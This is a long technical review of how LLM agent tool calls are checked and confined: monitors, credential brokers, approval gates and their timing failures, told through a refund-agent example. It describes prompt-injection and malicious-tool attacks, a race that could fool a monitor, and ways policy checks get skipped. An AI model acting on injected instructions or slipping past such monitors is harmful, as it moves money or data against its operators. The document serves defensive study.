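The AgentBouncer evaluation paired 85 harmful goals with real programming tasks and delivered each goal in four ways: an injected instruction, a malicious tool, a script planted on the machine, and a poisoned code repository. Of these 340 attacks, 99.41% succeeded without a defence and 10.59% with AgentBouncer. Without attacks, the agent completed 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. AgentBouncer raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost of model calls by 38%, or less than half a US cent.

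The results for malicious tools are the best evidence for checking below the dispatch point. These tools succeeded in 7.06% of cases against AgentBouncer, 89.41% against AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to proposed tool calls, and 100% against Drift, which uses a model to compare each call with a plan. AgentSentinel monitors system events but kills the process only after they occur, and 50.59% of the malicious tools achieved their goal before it did so or without being detected.

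Most of the attacks that succeeded against AgentBouncer involved operations that don't look harmful in isolation, such as reading a configuration file. Five of the 20 attempts to add malicious code to a file that runs whenever a user opens a shell also succeeded, because the arbiter receives the file's name but not the text that the tool is writing. Attacks succeeded twice as often when the attacker could put text into the task description, which the arbiter reads. When the arbiter was removed and every request outside the profile was refused, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks.

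AgentBouncer also relies on the mechanism that the Linux manual page rules out for security policy. One thread of a malicious tool could ask to open a harmless file, and another could change the file name after AgentBouncer approved the request. Joos and Pradel count malicious tools among the threats but don't discuss this race. Their 10.59% is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who knows how the monitor works.

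### What each system trusts, and the boundary it needs

Hempel and colleagues trust the host machine, the virtual-machine software and the monitor, but nothing inside the microVM. They must also assume that the model provider won't help the attacker, because traffic to the provider passes freely. If these assumptions hold, even a fully hostile agent can't produce an effect that bypasses the monitor. The monitor may still release a harmful effect, though. It can't match values that the agent has disguised, for example by encoding a secret before sending it, and a misled oracle can approve a bad request.

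Joos and Pradel trust more: the kernel, the installed system programs, the agent framework, the model provider and the user's good faith. Their default profile contains only permissions, so every refusal comes from the arbiter, except those made by the fixed rule on connections. The arbiter is a language model, which is nothing like the small, verifiable mechanism Anderson asked for.

Kairos needs the virtual machine because its guarantee requires that the three channels be the only ways out. In its tests, AgentBouncer ran the tools in a container separate from both the agent and the monitor. On a developer's own machine, the operator would have to add profile rules to keep tools from tampering with AgentBouncer. The test agent worked through shell commands, which already run as separate processes, but in the refund agent, `issue_refund` and the framework make their system calls from the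 same process. The shop would have to move the tool into a container or let AgentBouncer supervise the whole application. If it supervised the whole application, AgentBouncer could no longer tell for certain which of two simultaneous tools had made a system call.

Both designs add the boundary that in-process tools lacked, along with the monitor. Kairos puts the boundary around the whole agent, which covers every route to the payment service but leaves `issue_refund`, the calculator and the payment key inside it together. AgentBouncer puts the boundary between the agent and its tools, so a shop that adopted the tested design would no longer run those tools in the agent process.

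## The view that authority should be moved out of the agent process

Kairos keeps the payment key inside the virtual machine with the agent. Proponents of moving authority out of the agent process would first remove the key. An agent process with no key and no other means of paying can't send 950 euros to anyone. It can only send a payment request to another program, which can reject it.

This matters most for the routes that were hardest to close. A direct call, a malicious library and a hostile expression in the calculator would all end in the same request to the program that holds the key. The shop no longer has to find every piece of code that might start a payment, because only that program can complete one. The framework and its libraries are also no longer part of the trusted computing base for refunds. The process boundary serves as the wall in Saltzer and Schroeder's picture, which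 the key lacked inside the agent process.

Ma and Schmid argue in *SecureClaw* (2026) that checking a tool's arguments is no substitute for moving authority out of the agent process. Some tools have effects but take no arguments, so the check has nothing to inspect.

Moving only the authorization decision out of the agent process is not enough if the agent keeps tools that can act without it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, connected an external authorization gateway to two agent runtimes and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools, without going through the gateway. Of Kodathala's three remedies, the strongest is a broker that keeps credentials off the agent's machine. The other two are a checker that looks for leftover tools and a restricted network.

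A shop can remove the agent process's authority to pay by moving both the refund function and the key out of the process, moving out only the key, or having the payment service limit what the key can do.

### A separate worker for the refund function

In the first arrangement, `issue_refund` runs in a worker, a separate process that holds the payment key. The agent process keeps a short function of the same name, which sends the worker a message and waits for the answer. When the model proposes the 950-euro refund, the worker looks up the order in the shop's database, finds the account on file, compares the amount with the limit, and refuses. The worker doesn't need the agent to supply an account, so the shop should remove that argument from the function.

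The worker must also identify which customer is asking, and hostile code in the agent process could supply a false identity. Kodathala's gateway therefore has each user sign every message with a secret key. In the shop's case, the fraudster may be a genuine customer, so a valid signature would prove only who sent the ticket, and the rule about the account would still have to stop the payment.

SecureClaw splits the worker's job among several trusted programs. The agent proposes an action, and a gateway adds the caller and session from its own records. The gateway then writes the whole request $\rho$ in a fixed form and computes

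$$h = \text{HMAC-SHA256}(k_{\text{bind}}, \text{Canon}(\rho))$$

Here $h$ is a short code that depends on every field of the request and on a secret key $k_{\text{bind}}$ that the agent doesn't have. A policy engine attaches its approval to $h$. An executor, the only program that can contact the outside service, computes $h$ again from the request it is about to send and checks that the approval is recent and unused. If hostile code changes the account after approval, the codes no longer match and the executor doesn't send the request.

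Ma and Schmid tested this with GPT-4o-mini. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. They also gave the agent reference numbers and short summaries in place of sensitive data. This addresses a separate risk, since an agent without the payment key can still leak a customer's address. On AgentLeak, a benchmark for such leaks, the share of attacked cases with a leak fell from 94% to 3%. SecureClaw guarantees that the executor carries out only approved requests, but the executor will still pay 950 euros if the shop's policy omits the 200-euro limit.

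*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports less favorable results. Its agents run commands and modify files, with a policy gate and an executor between the agent and the operating system. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time with direct execution and 7.7% with the full design. Without the operating-system sandbox around the executor, they succeeded 30.8% of the time, so the sandbox stopped many attacks that the gate missed. The deployed version wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. The benchmark also exposed four implementation defects that design review had missed. A worker that performs one kind of refund can fail in far fewer ways than an executor for arbitrary commands, but the shop would still have to test it.

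GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a form of this arrangement in a service that runs coding agents on software repositories. The agent has read-only access and can only stage its changes. After the agent finishes, separate jobs filter the staged changes, enforce limits such as three proposed code changes per run, and then write to the repository.

A shop could likewise have its agent list proposed refunds for a later job to pay. The job would receive all the refunds from one conversation together, so it could easily detect five refunds of 190 euros each. But the agent couldn't tell the customer that the money had been sent, because the job wouldn't pay any refunds until the conversation ended.

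### A broker for the payment key

In the second arrangement, `issue_refund` stays in the agent process but no longer has the payment key. It sends its web request to a credential broker, which adds the key and forwards the request to the payment service. The developer may have to change only an address in the code.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker of this kind for agents in healthcare. An audit of the existing agents found keys in shell start-up files, in configuration files that any user could read, and in the agents' working folders. The new design puts all keys in a separate container beside each agent. An attacker who takes over the agent can then use the broker but can't copy a key to use elsewhere later.

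The broker in that design limits the rate, destination and size of requests. None of these limits would stop the fraudulent refund, which is one small message to a permitted destination. The broker would add the key and the payment service would send the 950 euros. Keeping the key secret prevents its theft, but the shop's main problem is misuse of the key.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test that shows the same division. Agent code named a connector and completed an authenticated call without holding the credential, and the vault gave no credential to unrelated sites. All the requests in the test were read-only, and the paper lists the authorization of individual actions among the remaining risks.

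The broker must be able to interpret the refund call in order to block it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a proxy that translates each call into an operation, a resource and the fields that the policy governs. For the shop, the operation would be a refund, the resource would be an order, and the fields would be the amount and account. The hosting platform gives the proxy the calling agent's identity, so hostile code can't get a more lenient policy by naming a different agent in the call. The released prototype sits between an in-process tool caller and its backends, much as a broker would in the refund agent, though the backends are mock-ups.

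### Limits at the payment service

The third arrangement could leave the function and a key in the agent process, provided the key has limited authority. The payment service would refuse any refund above 200 euros or to any account other than the one on the order. This check would be the hardest to avoid, because the service moves the money. It would stop the calculator and a thief using the key from another computer equally well.

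The difficulty is that the service needs the shop's rules to enforce them. It could store a ceiling with the key, since a ceiling is a single number. But the correct account is in the shop's order database, so the service could check the account only if it had its own record of the original payment.

A simpler version splits the checks between the target service and a broker. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), which concerns agents that manage computing infrastructure, the target services accept changes only from the broker's own identities, so they reject any request that comes straight from the agent, whatever it contains. The broker compares each request with a certificate issued earlier, and checks that nobody has revoked the certificate and that the system hasn't changed since it was issued. A payment service that could restrict refunds to one identity would give the shop the same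 protection, even if it had no information about ceilings or orders.

A service could also accept narrower permissions in place of a general key. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) presents a broker of about 160 lines of Python that issues signed, short-lived tokens. When one agent delegates work to another, the broker exchanges the token for a narrower one. For example, a token for refunds up to 200 euros could become one for a single refund on order 4711. An agent can't remove a restriction, because it would need the broker's secret to sign the altered token. In the paper's design the broker checks these restrictions, and a payment service would have to adopt the token format before it could check them itself.

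All three arrangements fail if the agent process can find another way to pay, such as an old key in a backup script. *AID-Guard* (2026) therefore requires the operator to list every credential, endpoint, process and socket that could produce a protected effect, and to record each change. Complete mediation still depends on an inventory, as it does with FORGE's wrapped libraries. But a shop probably has far fewer ways to authenticate to its payment service than Python code has to open a connection, so the list should be shorter and change less often.

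### Solace's split by tool type

In Solace Agent Mesh, a commercial agent platform, a tool's type determines where it runs. Solace's *Configuring Tools* explains that tools built into the platform run inside the agent's process, where code "has full access to the agent's memory and is not sandboxed". Tools that customers write in Python or Go run in isolation in a separate program, the Secure Tool Runtime. The agent and the runtime communicate through an event broker, which passes messages between programs. An operator can't change this split for an individual agent.

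As a Python function, `issue_refund` would therefore run outside the agent process. But Solace can also generate tools from an OpenAPI specification, a standard description of a web service. If the shop generated its refund tool from the payment service's specification, the tool would run in the agent process and use a payment key from the agent's configuration.

Even the Python version doesn't move authority fully out of the agent process. Solace sends a remote tool its credentials in the message that invokes it, and the agent's side publishes that message. Other code in the agent process has full access to its memory, so it could presumably read the credentials before the message is sent. An organization that wanted the protection of a separate worker would have to give the worker its credentials another way.

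Solace also compares the user's permissions with those a tool requires, once before showing the tool to the model and again before running it. This determines who may issue refunds but doesn't limit the amount.

### SoundGate's four rules

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, presents the most thoroughly checked design in this group. Khan found that approval pauses and cancellations in popular agent frameworks don't reliably stop effects, and then built SoundGate, a small Rust program that runs in its own process. A wrapper around each tool requests permission from SoundGate and causes the effect only if SoundGate returns "release".

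The wrapper sends the identity of the current run, a label for the effect, and a flag that says whether a person must approve it. Khan's example of a label is `refund:{order_id}`, which for order 4711 gives `refund:4711`. SoundGate then applies four rules:

1. **Hold until decided.** If the effect needs approval, SoundGate holds it until someone decides, however long that takes.

2. **A rejection cancels.** Once someone has rejected an effect, SoundGate refuses it even if the agent submits it again.

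3. **No duplicate on replay.** Some frameworks repeat a step when they resume after a pause. SoundGate releases each combination of run and label only once.

4. **No effect after cancellation.** When an operator cancels a run, SoundGate drops whatever it was holding for that run and refuses anything that arrives late.

These rules control when an effect may happen, and none refers to accounts or amounts. SoundGate would hold the 950-euro refund only if the wrapper set the approval flag, and a person or a separate policy program would still have to reject it.

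What SoundGate blocks depends heavily on the label. With the label `refund:4711`, it blocks the second of five 190-euro refunds on order 4711, but also any legitimate second refund on that order in the same run. A new conversation would normally be a new run, in which SoundGate would release the same label again. Khan also suggests computing labels from the arguments. Refunds of 190 and 189 euros on the same order would then have different labels, and the duplicate rule would stop neither.

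SoundGate also never handles the payment. The wrapper makes it after receiving "release", so hostile code in the agent process could obtain approval for a legitimate refund and send a different one. SecureClaw's executor catches this because it compares the approval with the request it is about to send. Khan's threat model for SoundGate excludes tools that give the gate false information.

### What Khan proved and what Khan tested

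Khan wrote a mathematical model of SoundGate's decision logic and checked it in three ways. A program verifier proved that the rules hold for requests handled one at a time. A model checker tried every order in which simultaneous requests could arrive in small cases, the largest of which had 74.8 million states. A third tool checked a proof that the rules hold for any number of runs and labels.

These proofs are about the model. To check whether the Rust program matches it, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on both and found no difference in their answers. In three small scenarios, another tool explored every way two threads could compete inside the real program. Khan calls these results evidence from testing and does not claim to have proved that the program matches the model.

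The effort found two bugs that ordinary tests had missed. In one, an agent could resubmit a held effect with the approval flag switched off. SoundGate released it but kept the original entry, so a later approval could release the effect again. The shop would have issued the refund twice, first without approval and then with it.

Khan doesn't verify the code that reads network messages, the Rust standard library or the operating system. In a separate test, none of 180,000 malformed messages caused a release. SoundGate comes closer to Anderson's third requirement than most agent monitors, partly because its rules are simple. A program that also had to decide whether a refund was justified would be harder to verify.

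SoundGate adds too little delay to be an obstacle. In 20 simulated retail conversations with a GPT-4o agent, which lasted more than 30 seconds on average, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write and at most 3.3. SoundGate refused none of the 20 writes, but the test approved each one immediately, so the measured delay excludes any wait for a person's approval.

### Two kernel routes to the gate

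A wrapper protects only the tools that have one. Khan provides a program that searches the code for unwrapped tools, but it misses calls constructed at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries. Khan therefore built two ways for the Linux kernel to force network traffic to the gate.

The first is a network namespace, which gives a group of processes its own view of the network. Khan's contains only the loopback interface, through which programs on the same machine communicate. SoundGate runs inside the namespace, and any outside connection fails because there is no path out. Khan repeated the repair tests for five Python frameworks, including LangGraph, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, under this restriction, and all passed.

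The second route uses eBPF programs attached to a control group, a set of processes that Linux manages together. The programs check each new connection, and each message sent without a connection, over both IPv4 and IPv6, and refuse every destination except SoundGate. With either route, a tool whose developer forgot the wrapper produces an error the first time it tries to reach the network, instead of letting the effect through unnoticed.

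Neither route covers effects that a tool causes through shared files, shared memory or local channels between processes. If the shop's nightly job pays whatever refunds it finds in a file, a tool could add a 950-euro refund to that file without touching the network. Khan closes these gaps with a seccomp filter, which blocked all three channels for an unwrapped test tool that could otherwise use them. The filter refuses every file write, so Khan instead uses Landlock rules for tools that need to write files. These rules allow writes only inside a chosen folder. All of this works only on Linux.

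A more basic obstacle is that in-process tools can't reach the payment service, even after a release, if the agent process can reach only SoundGate. The framework can't reach the model provider either. This problem didn't arise in Khan's confined tests, which used scripted planners and needed no outside service. A shop would have to add one program outside the boundary to make payments and another to carry model traffic. GitHub has a proxy that carries model traffic and holds the credentials for the model provider. The payment program could likewise hold the payment key, but SoundGate would then be guarding a worker separate from the agent process.

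### ARM's condition

In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) claims that a monitor called ARM has all three of Anderson's properties. ARM is a proxy for MCP messages and runs in its own process. Chinaei argues that the agent can't bypass ARM because ARM is the only proxy between the model and the tools, and can't tamper with ARM because ARM runs separately. ARM's four layers of fixed rules, written in about 910 lines of Python, are meant to be simple enough to analyse.

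The first claim holds only if the operator routes every tool call through the proxy. Chinaei acknowledges that this is "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee". An in-process tool breaks the assumption because its calls produce no MCP message. For agents with in-process tools, Chinaei tells developers to call ARM's `evaluate()` function before each tool runs. This is a check at the dispatch point, and the payment key stays in the agent process. SoundGate depends on the same assumption, but Khan's kernel routes let an operator enforce it for network traffic.

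ARM also addresses a leak that other monitors don't. A refusal can reveal, for example, that a protected file exists, and an injected instruction can have the agent email that fact to an outsider. ARM therefore treats the next tool call after a refusal as suspect and blocks it. In the shop, if a request for 950 euros were refused, ARM would block a correct refund of 190 euros that came next. Under the published procedure, that second refusal would make the following call suspect too. Chinaei expects some false alarms but tested only three constructed attacks and reports no false alarm rate. FORGE's agents, by contrast, usually finished their tasks after a refusal by trying something else.

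### The price of separation

A function in the agent process can receive any object the application has. A separate worker receives a message, so the sender has to turn each argument into text or bytes. An order number and an amount are easy to send this way, but an open database transaction can't be sent, and neither can LangChain's hidden `runtime` argument in its original form. The developer has to decide which facts the tool needs and send only those. Solace lists the extra message, the sandbox and the language boundary among the drawbacks of its separate runtime, which also requires a manifest entry for each Python tool.

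The two processes can also have different records of what happened. If the worker makes a refund and crashes before it replies, the agent process can't tell whether the customer has the money. A gate like SoundGate can block a second attempt, but it can't check whether the first succeeded or reverse it. Some payments take two steps, an authorization and then a capture. Khan's design would treat these as separate effects, so a person could approve the first and reject the second, leaving the authorization in place.

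The new programs need maintenance and protection of their own. Kodathala's design fails if an attacker takes over the gateway's host, and SecureClaw's fails if the attacker controls the gateway or the executor. SoundGate's wrapper refuses every effect when it can't reach the gate, so an outage would stop all refunds. GitHub's isolated coding agents still needed the compilers and scripts on the host machine, so GitHub had to give them a read-only view of the host's files and hide selected folders.

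This overhead depends on how many tools carry authority. The refund agent might need one worker that offers one operation with two arguments, while the calculator stays in the agent process because it holds no credentials. An agent that also sends email, edits orders and books couriers would need a worker or a broker for each credential those tasks use.

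## Does a check inside the process cover every effect?

Supporters of in-process checks argue that a developer has only one place to guard, because the framework turns every proposed call into a function call there. Critics reply that some effects never pass through that place, and that others happen at the wrong time, such as while a manager is still deciding. Both problems can occur even when no one has written malicious code.

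*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves that a monitor can hold any agent to a written contract, assuming that each effect reaches the monitor before it happens and can't happen if the monitor denies it. This assumption requires both full coverage and correct timing, and either can fail without the other. Coverage fails if a nightly job pays refunds without consulting the monitor. Timing can fail even when a call goes through the dispatch point normally, for example if a refund goes out while the agent is still waiting for a manager's decision.

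### What a pause should stop

The best evidence on timing comes from Khan, who tested what happens when a person pauses, rejects or cancels an agent's work, or when a deadline passes. Khan compared each framework with what an operator would expect: nothing that needs approval happens before the decision, a rejected action never happens, resuming doesn't repeat an action, and nothing more happens after a cancellation or timeout. No framework formally promises this behavior, and Khan infers the expectations from the features' names and documentation. For instance, LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that a pause covers more than one branch of the graph.

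For each framework, Khan wrote the smallest program that could violate the expectation. Ordinary functions stood in for tools and added a line to a log at the point where a real tool would commit its effect. No language model took part, so the results depend only on the framework. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation:

- **Approval.** An approval request and an effect run in parallel, and the effect happens during the pause.
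- **Rejection.** The person rejects the request, but the parallel effect has already happened.
- **Replay.** A step causes an effect and then asks for approval. After the person approves, the effect happens again.
- **Cancellation.** The caller learns that the run has been cancelled, and the effect happens afterwards.
- **Timeout.** The caller learns that time has run out, and the effect happens afterwards.

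The rejection failure follows from the approval failure, so it isn't independent evidence.

### A refund during a pause

Suppose a customer complains that order 4711 arrived broken. The model returns two calls in one turn: `send_replacement` for the order, and `issue_refund` for 190 euros to the account on file. The shop requires a manager's approval for replacements. The refund is within policy, so a check at the dispatch point allows it. In LangGraph, the rest could go like this:

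1. LangGraph starts the two calls as parallel branches of one step.

2. The replacement branch calls `interrupt()`, LangGraph's function for requesting human input, and stops.

3. The refund branch carries on. `issue_refund` contacts the payment service, and the money leaves.

4. The step ends. LangGraph tells the application that the run is waiting for a decision.

5. The manager finds that the customer has made the same complaint about three other orders, and rejects the request. The replacement stays in the warehouse, but the shop has already paid the refund.

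Khan reproduced this pattern with a tool that sent a real web request. The request arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection, a gap set by a delay in the test script. A faster manager wouldn't have prevented the request, because the application can deliver a decision only after LangGraph returns control to it, and the effect happens before that.

A developer could object that nobody marked the refund as needing approval. Designers disagree about what a pause should stop. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets an agent continue with other tasks while an approval is pending, so that one risky operation doesn't block the whole session. In a LangChain forum thread, *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, one reply says that "there is no partial interrupt() inside one run". *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime that executes calls in batches after they pass permission checks and confirmation.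 If the runtime settles every confirmation in a batch before it starts any call, the refund would wait for the manager.

### Results for six frameworks

The table shows Khan's results. A worker thread is a separate thread that a framework uses to run a tool that would otherwise hold up the rest of the program.

| Framework | Parallel effect during the pause | Effect repeated on resume | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
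|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | On a worker thread only | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | On a worker thread only | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | On a worker thread only | No |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes, on a worker thread | Effect happens, then a late error |

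All five implementations with an approval gate before execution let the parallel effect through. Only four of the designs are independent, because LangGraph.js is a JavaScript port of LangGraph.

The "No" entries show that frameworks can avoid some of these failures. Three frameworks save completed work and don't repeat it on resume. The OpenAI SDK rejects a timeout on a synchronous tool, which it couldn't stop. Cancellation works for purely asynchronous Python tools in three frameworks but fails for the same logic in JavaScript, so whether "cancel" stops a refund can depend on how someone wrote the function.

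Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval pause. All 577 effects that ran in parallel with the pause, in the same step, happened before the approval decision. None of the 363 effects placed after the pause did, nor did any of the 331 effects on other branches scheduled for a later step. The forum reply is therefore nearly right. LangGraph starts no new step during a pause, but it finishes the current one.

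These numbers also narrow Khan's claim. Khan gives the example of an operator who requires approval before a refund, but a refund placed behind its own approval request did wait. The leak affects a refund that runs alongside a different approval request. The shop can prevent it in LangGraph by requesting approval inside `issue_refund`, before the payment. If the payment came first, the shop would pay twice, because LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from its start.

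### CrewAI and the loss of approved work

Khan left CrewAI out of the approval count because its human-input hook collects feedback after a tool has run. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different CrewAI feature, a feedback step in a workflow, in the later version 1.15.37. The step suppressed the protected effect in all 672 trials that ended in a rejection, so CrewAI can stop an effect in advance.

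In 336 of the 672 trials that ended in approval, however, the approved effect never happened. CrewAI recorded the approval but didn't reschedule the approved work after certain parallel or branching steps. A shop with this fault would tell customers that their refunds had been approved and never pay them. When Deng and colleagues repaired a copy of CrewAI's source code, all 672 effects happened. The trials were variations on 42 proposals, so the one-half rate is weak evidence of how often the fault would occur in ordinary use.

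Google's Agent Development Kit also failed to carry out some approved actions. In all three test tasks, it carried out only one of two order cancellations when a reviewer approved both in one reply. It carried out both when the approvals arrived in separate replies.

An approval can also become outdated. In a banking test with the framework Agno, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then used up the money, and Agno made the transfer anyway in all four such cases with each of three models. The same could happen when a manager approves a 190-euro refund because nobody has refunded the order yet. To prevent this, `issue_refund` would have to check the order again after the approval and just before the payment.

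### How often models trigger the leak

The approval leak can occur only when a model requests several actions at once. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted the turns in which a sensitive call appeared with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o paired the two in 14% of the runs in which it made the sensitive call, Llama 3.3 70B in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%. DeepSeek V4-flash never did. Rates varied widely between tasks. On one clean-up task, the rate was 75% for GPT-4o and 90% for Llama, both older models.

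The software between the model and the test can hide this behaviour. Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama almost never combined calls when Khan reached them through a shared routing service, but they didn't combine harmless lookups there either. The rates above for those three models come from other connections, and two of the three rates are for a newer version of the model.

Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and ran three tasks known to trigger the pattern. The effect happened during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. It leaked every time a model combined the calls. With GPT-4o, it also leaked in 121 of 300 LlamaIndex runs and 143 of 300 LangGraph.js runs. No effects leaked when SoundGate admitted each one.

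The test program's layout explains much of this. Khan put the approval pause on one branch and the sensitive action on another, so every combined turn was certain to run the action before approval. If the pause had been inside the sensitive tool, the same turns would presumably have run only the harmless lookup before approval. The 215 runs show that live models produce the pattern and that real frameworks then execute it, but not that 18% of approvals fail.

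Ordinary tasks gave much lower rates. On tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark used to test FORGE, GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information in parallel and made changes one at a time. Of the 431 turns with tool calls, 71 contained a change, and none of those also contained a lookup. GPT-4o made two or more changes in nine of its 52 turns that contained a change, while Claude never made more than one per turn.

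That habit offers limited protection because some jobs require two actions, such as resolving a complaint with a refund and an email. When Khan asked GPT-4o to do things like merge code and announce the merge, the model requested both actions in one turn in all 500 runs. In tau-bench, 39% of retail tasks need at least two changes.

Injected text can also cause this pattern. Khan gave models a support ticket with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The refund went out during the pause in all 121 cases. A policy check on the account and amount would still have caught the 950-euro refund, because it doesn't depend on the pause.

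### Public reports and maintainers' responses

Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 direct reports of such failures in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern work that was repeated when a run resumed, five concern parallel pauses, and two concern cancelled runs that continued. Khan treats the count as a minimum and does not use it to estimate a rate.

The five reports on parallel pauses describe frameworks that mix up several pending requests. jamesheavey's LangGraph bug report includes a script that tests whether `ToolNode` collects every request when several tools run in parallel and each calls `interrupt()`. In another bug report on the same situation, three requests received the same identifier, so the application could resume only one of the tools. None of the five describes an effect that happened while someone was deciding, so the evidence for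 the leak comes from Khan's experiments. An operator might not notice such a leak, since the log would show a rejection and a refund, neither of them obviously wrong.

Maintainers have fixed parts of this. According to Khan, they merged a partial fix for single requests and closed three parallel-request bugs together in January 2026. A maintainer also filed an issue about a step that runs again after a person has answered only one of its two requests. That issue was still open as an enhancement in July 2026.

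In LangGraph, at least, repeating code on resume is documented behaviour. In another LangChain forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, someone replied, "That's not an anti-pattern; it's the contract," and recommended moving one-time work to an earlier step or saving a marker that it has been done. Khan reported a related LangGraph fault that developers can't fix by rearranging steps. If the program crashes while saving its progress, it may or may not repeat a completed step after restarting. Other developers reproduced duplicate effects, and three proposed changes would make LangGraph save the results first.

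### Whether the repair has to be outside the process

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a workflow can continue after a crash. Temporal did not repeat a completed effect, even when Khan forced it to replay the whole history. But an effect in one branch still happened while another branch waited for approval, and a tool could still finish after a timeout. Cancellation worked only for tools that regularly reported back to Temporal. Khan doesn't describe any of this as a violation of Temporal's guarantees, because nothing in its documentation suggests that waiting in one branch stops the others.

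Khan argues that any framework with parallel branches has three options. It can delay effects until it has settled every approval in the step, which gives up some parallelism. It can let effects happen during the pause. Or it can get permission from a separate component just before each effect. Khan put that component in another process, partly so that one fix would work for several frameworks, but acknowledges that a framework could build it in. The timing failures are therefore a reason to check each effect just before it happens, but they don't show that the check must run outside the process.

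LangChain already has an in-process check of this kind. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of asking for approval in Deep Agents, an agent harness that uses LangChain's review code. Batched review asks about all the calls in a model's turn together, and per-call review applies the answer at the point where each call executes. Both worked on the normal route, but LangChain middleware can also send calls straight to the component that runs tools, skipping the router that withholds rejected calls. Batched review failed in four of six workflows that took this shortcut. Per-call review succeeded in all nine of its workflows, including six that used the shortcut.

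### Calls that never reach the check

The shortcut is a coverage failure because the call never reaches the check. Running the check at a better time can't fix that. Ordinary development produces such calls in several ways.

The most familiar is a direct call between functions, such as the refund that `close_complaint` makes as its last step.

Helper functions often aren't registered as tools. A developer might move the payment code into a helper, `send_payment`, so that `issue_refund` and a monthly correction script can share it. The script then pays people without calling a tool, so a check on registered tools would miss those payments. A policy inside `issue_refund` would miss them too, unless the developer had moved it into `send_payment` along with the payment code.

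A hook may also never be attached. For example, someone might set up a second agent for the holiday season, copy the tools and forget the middleware. If the hook is attached but no policy is loaded, Microsoft's toolkit allows everything. FORGE's guarantee depends on its wrappers covering every relevant action.

Models sometimes invent tool names. In Khan's tests, Llama called tools that didn't exist in 117 of 1,000 runs. These calls are safe if the framework rejects unknown names. But if a developer adds a fallback that tries to carry them out anyway, that fallback is another way to cause effects and needs the same check.

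Xia and colleagues found that a correctly installed check can also stop running later. In DeepSeek Harness, one plugin sent proposed file edits to a policy service and another asked the operator for approval. The harness ran plugins in the order they had registered and stopped at the first one to answer. Xia and colleagues put the policy plugin first and confirmed that it checked an edit in "observe" mode. They then switched to "enforce" mode as documented, which registered the policy plugin again, behind the approval plugin, so the approval plugin answered first. The policy service evaluated none of the next five edits, and a prohibited one went ahead once the operator approved it.

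Both plugins remained active, and the harness gave no warning. The policy plugin still blocked forbidden file reads, so a quick test with a read would have missed the problem. Turning the approval plugin off and on again restored the policy check, but the next mode switch removed it. If the shop used this setup, a manager could approve the 950-euro refund assuming that the software had already compared the account with the order.

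Saved approvals caused a similar loss in OpenCode, a coding agent. After an operator chose "always" for file edits, a policy plugin that reviewed only requests awaiting approval no longer saw those edits, so the next prohibited one went through. The plugin worked as documented, but the documented behavior didn't meet the operator's needs.

Several repairs worked inside the process. In DeepSeek Harness, moving the approval question after all the plugins kept the policy check in place through the mode switch. Other repairs worked either after the switch or on a fresh start, but not both. A shop should therefore repeat its mock-payment test after restarts, configuration changes and saved approvals. The test should use a refund, because passing on one kind of action is little evidence about another.

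### What a static check can find

A static check reads the program's source code without running it. Khan provides one that takes a list of functions known to cause effects and reports any direct call to them from outside the approved wrapper. In the shop's code, it would treat these three lines differently:

```
issue_refund("4711", account, 190)
getattr(tools, action_name)("4711", account, 190)
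billing_library.settle(order)
```

The check would report the first line, where a developer has forgotten the wrapper, which is the most likely mistake. It would miss the second, because the function's name is in a variable that has no value until the program runs. It would also miss the third if `settle` makes a payment inside a library that the shop didn't write. And it can only look for functions on its list, so it would miss `send_payment` until someone added it. A clean report therefore doesn't establish complete mediation, and Khan claims only that the check makes accidental bypasses less likely.

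A static check also cannot find the lost policy check in DeepSeek Harness, because the code was the same before and after the switch and only the order of registration in the running program had changed.

A program may ignore the reviewer's answer even when a search confirms that it contains an approval step. Deng and colleagues ran 59 public workflows built with n8n, a workflow-automation tool, once with an approval and once with a rejection. Four carried out the protected action after a rejection, though all four had passed a source-level check for the presence of a gate. Three of them never checked the reviewer's decision. One sent a customer a reply, another queued a video, and the third published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the item's status to "Approved". Deng and colleagues' own checking tool now searches rejection branches for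 both mistakes.

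## Can code in the same process defeat the check?

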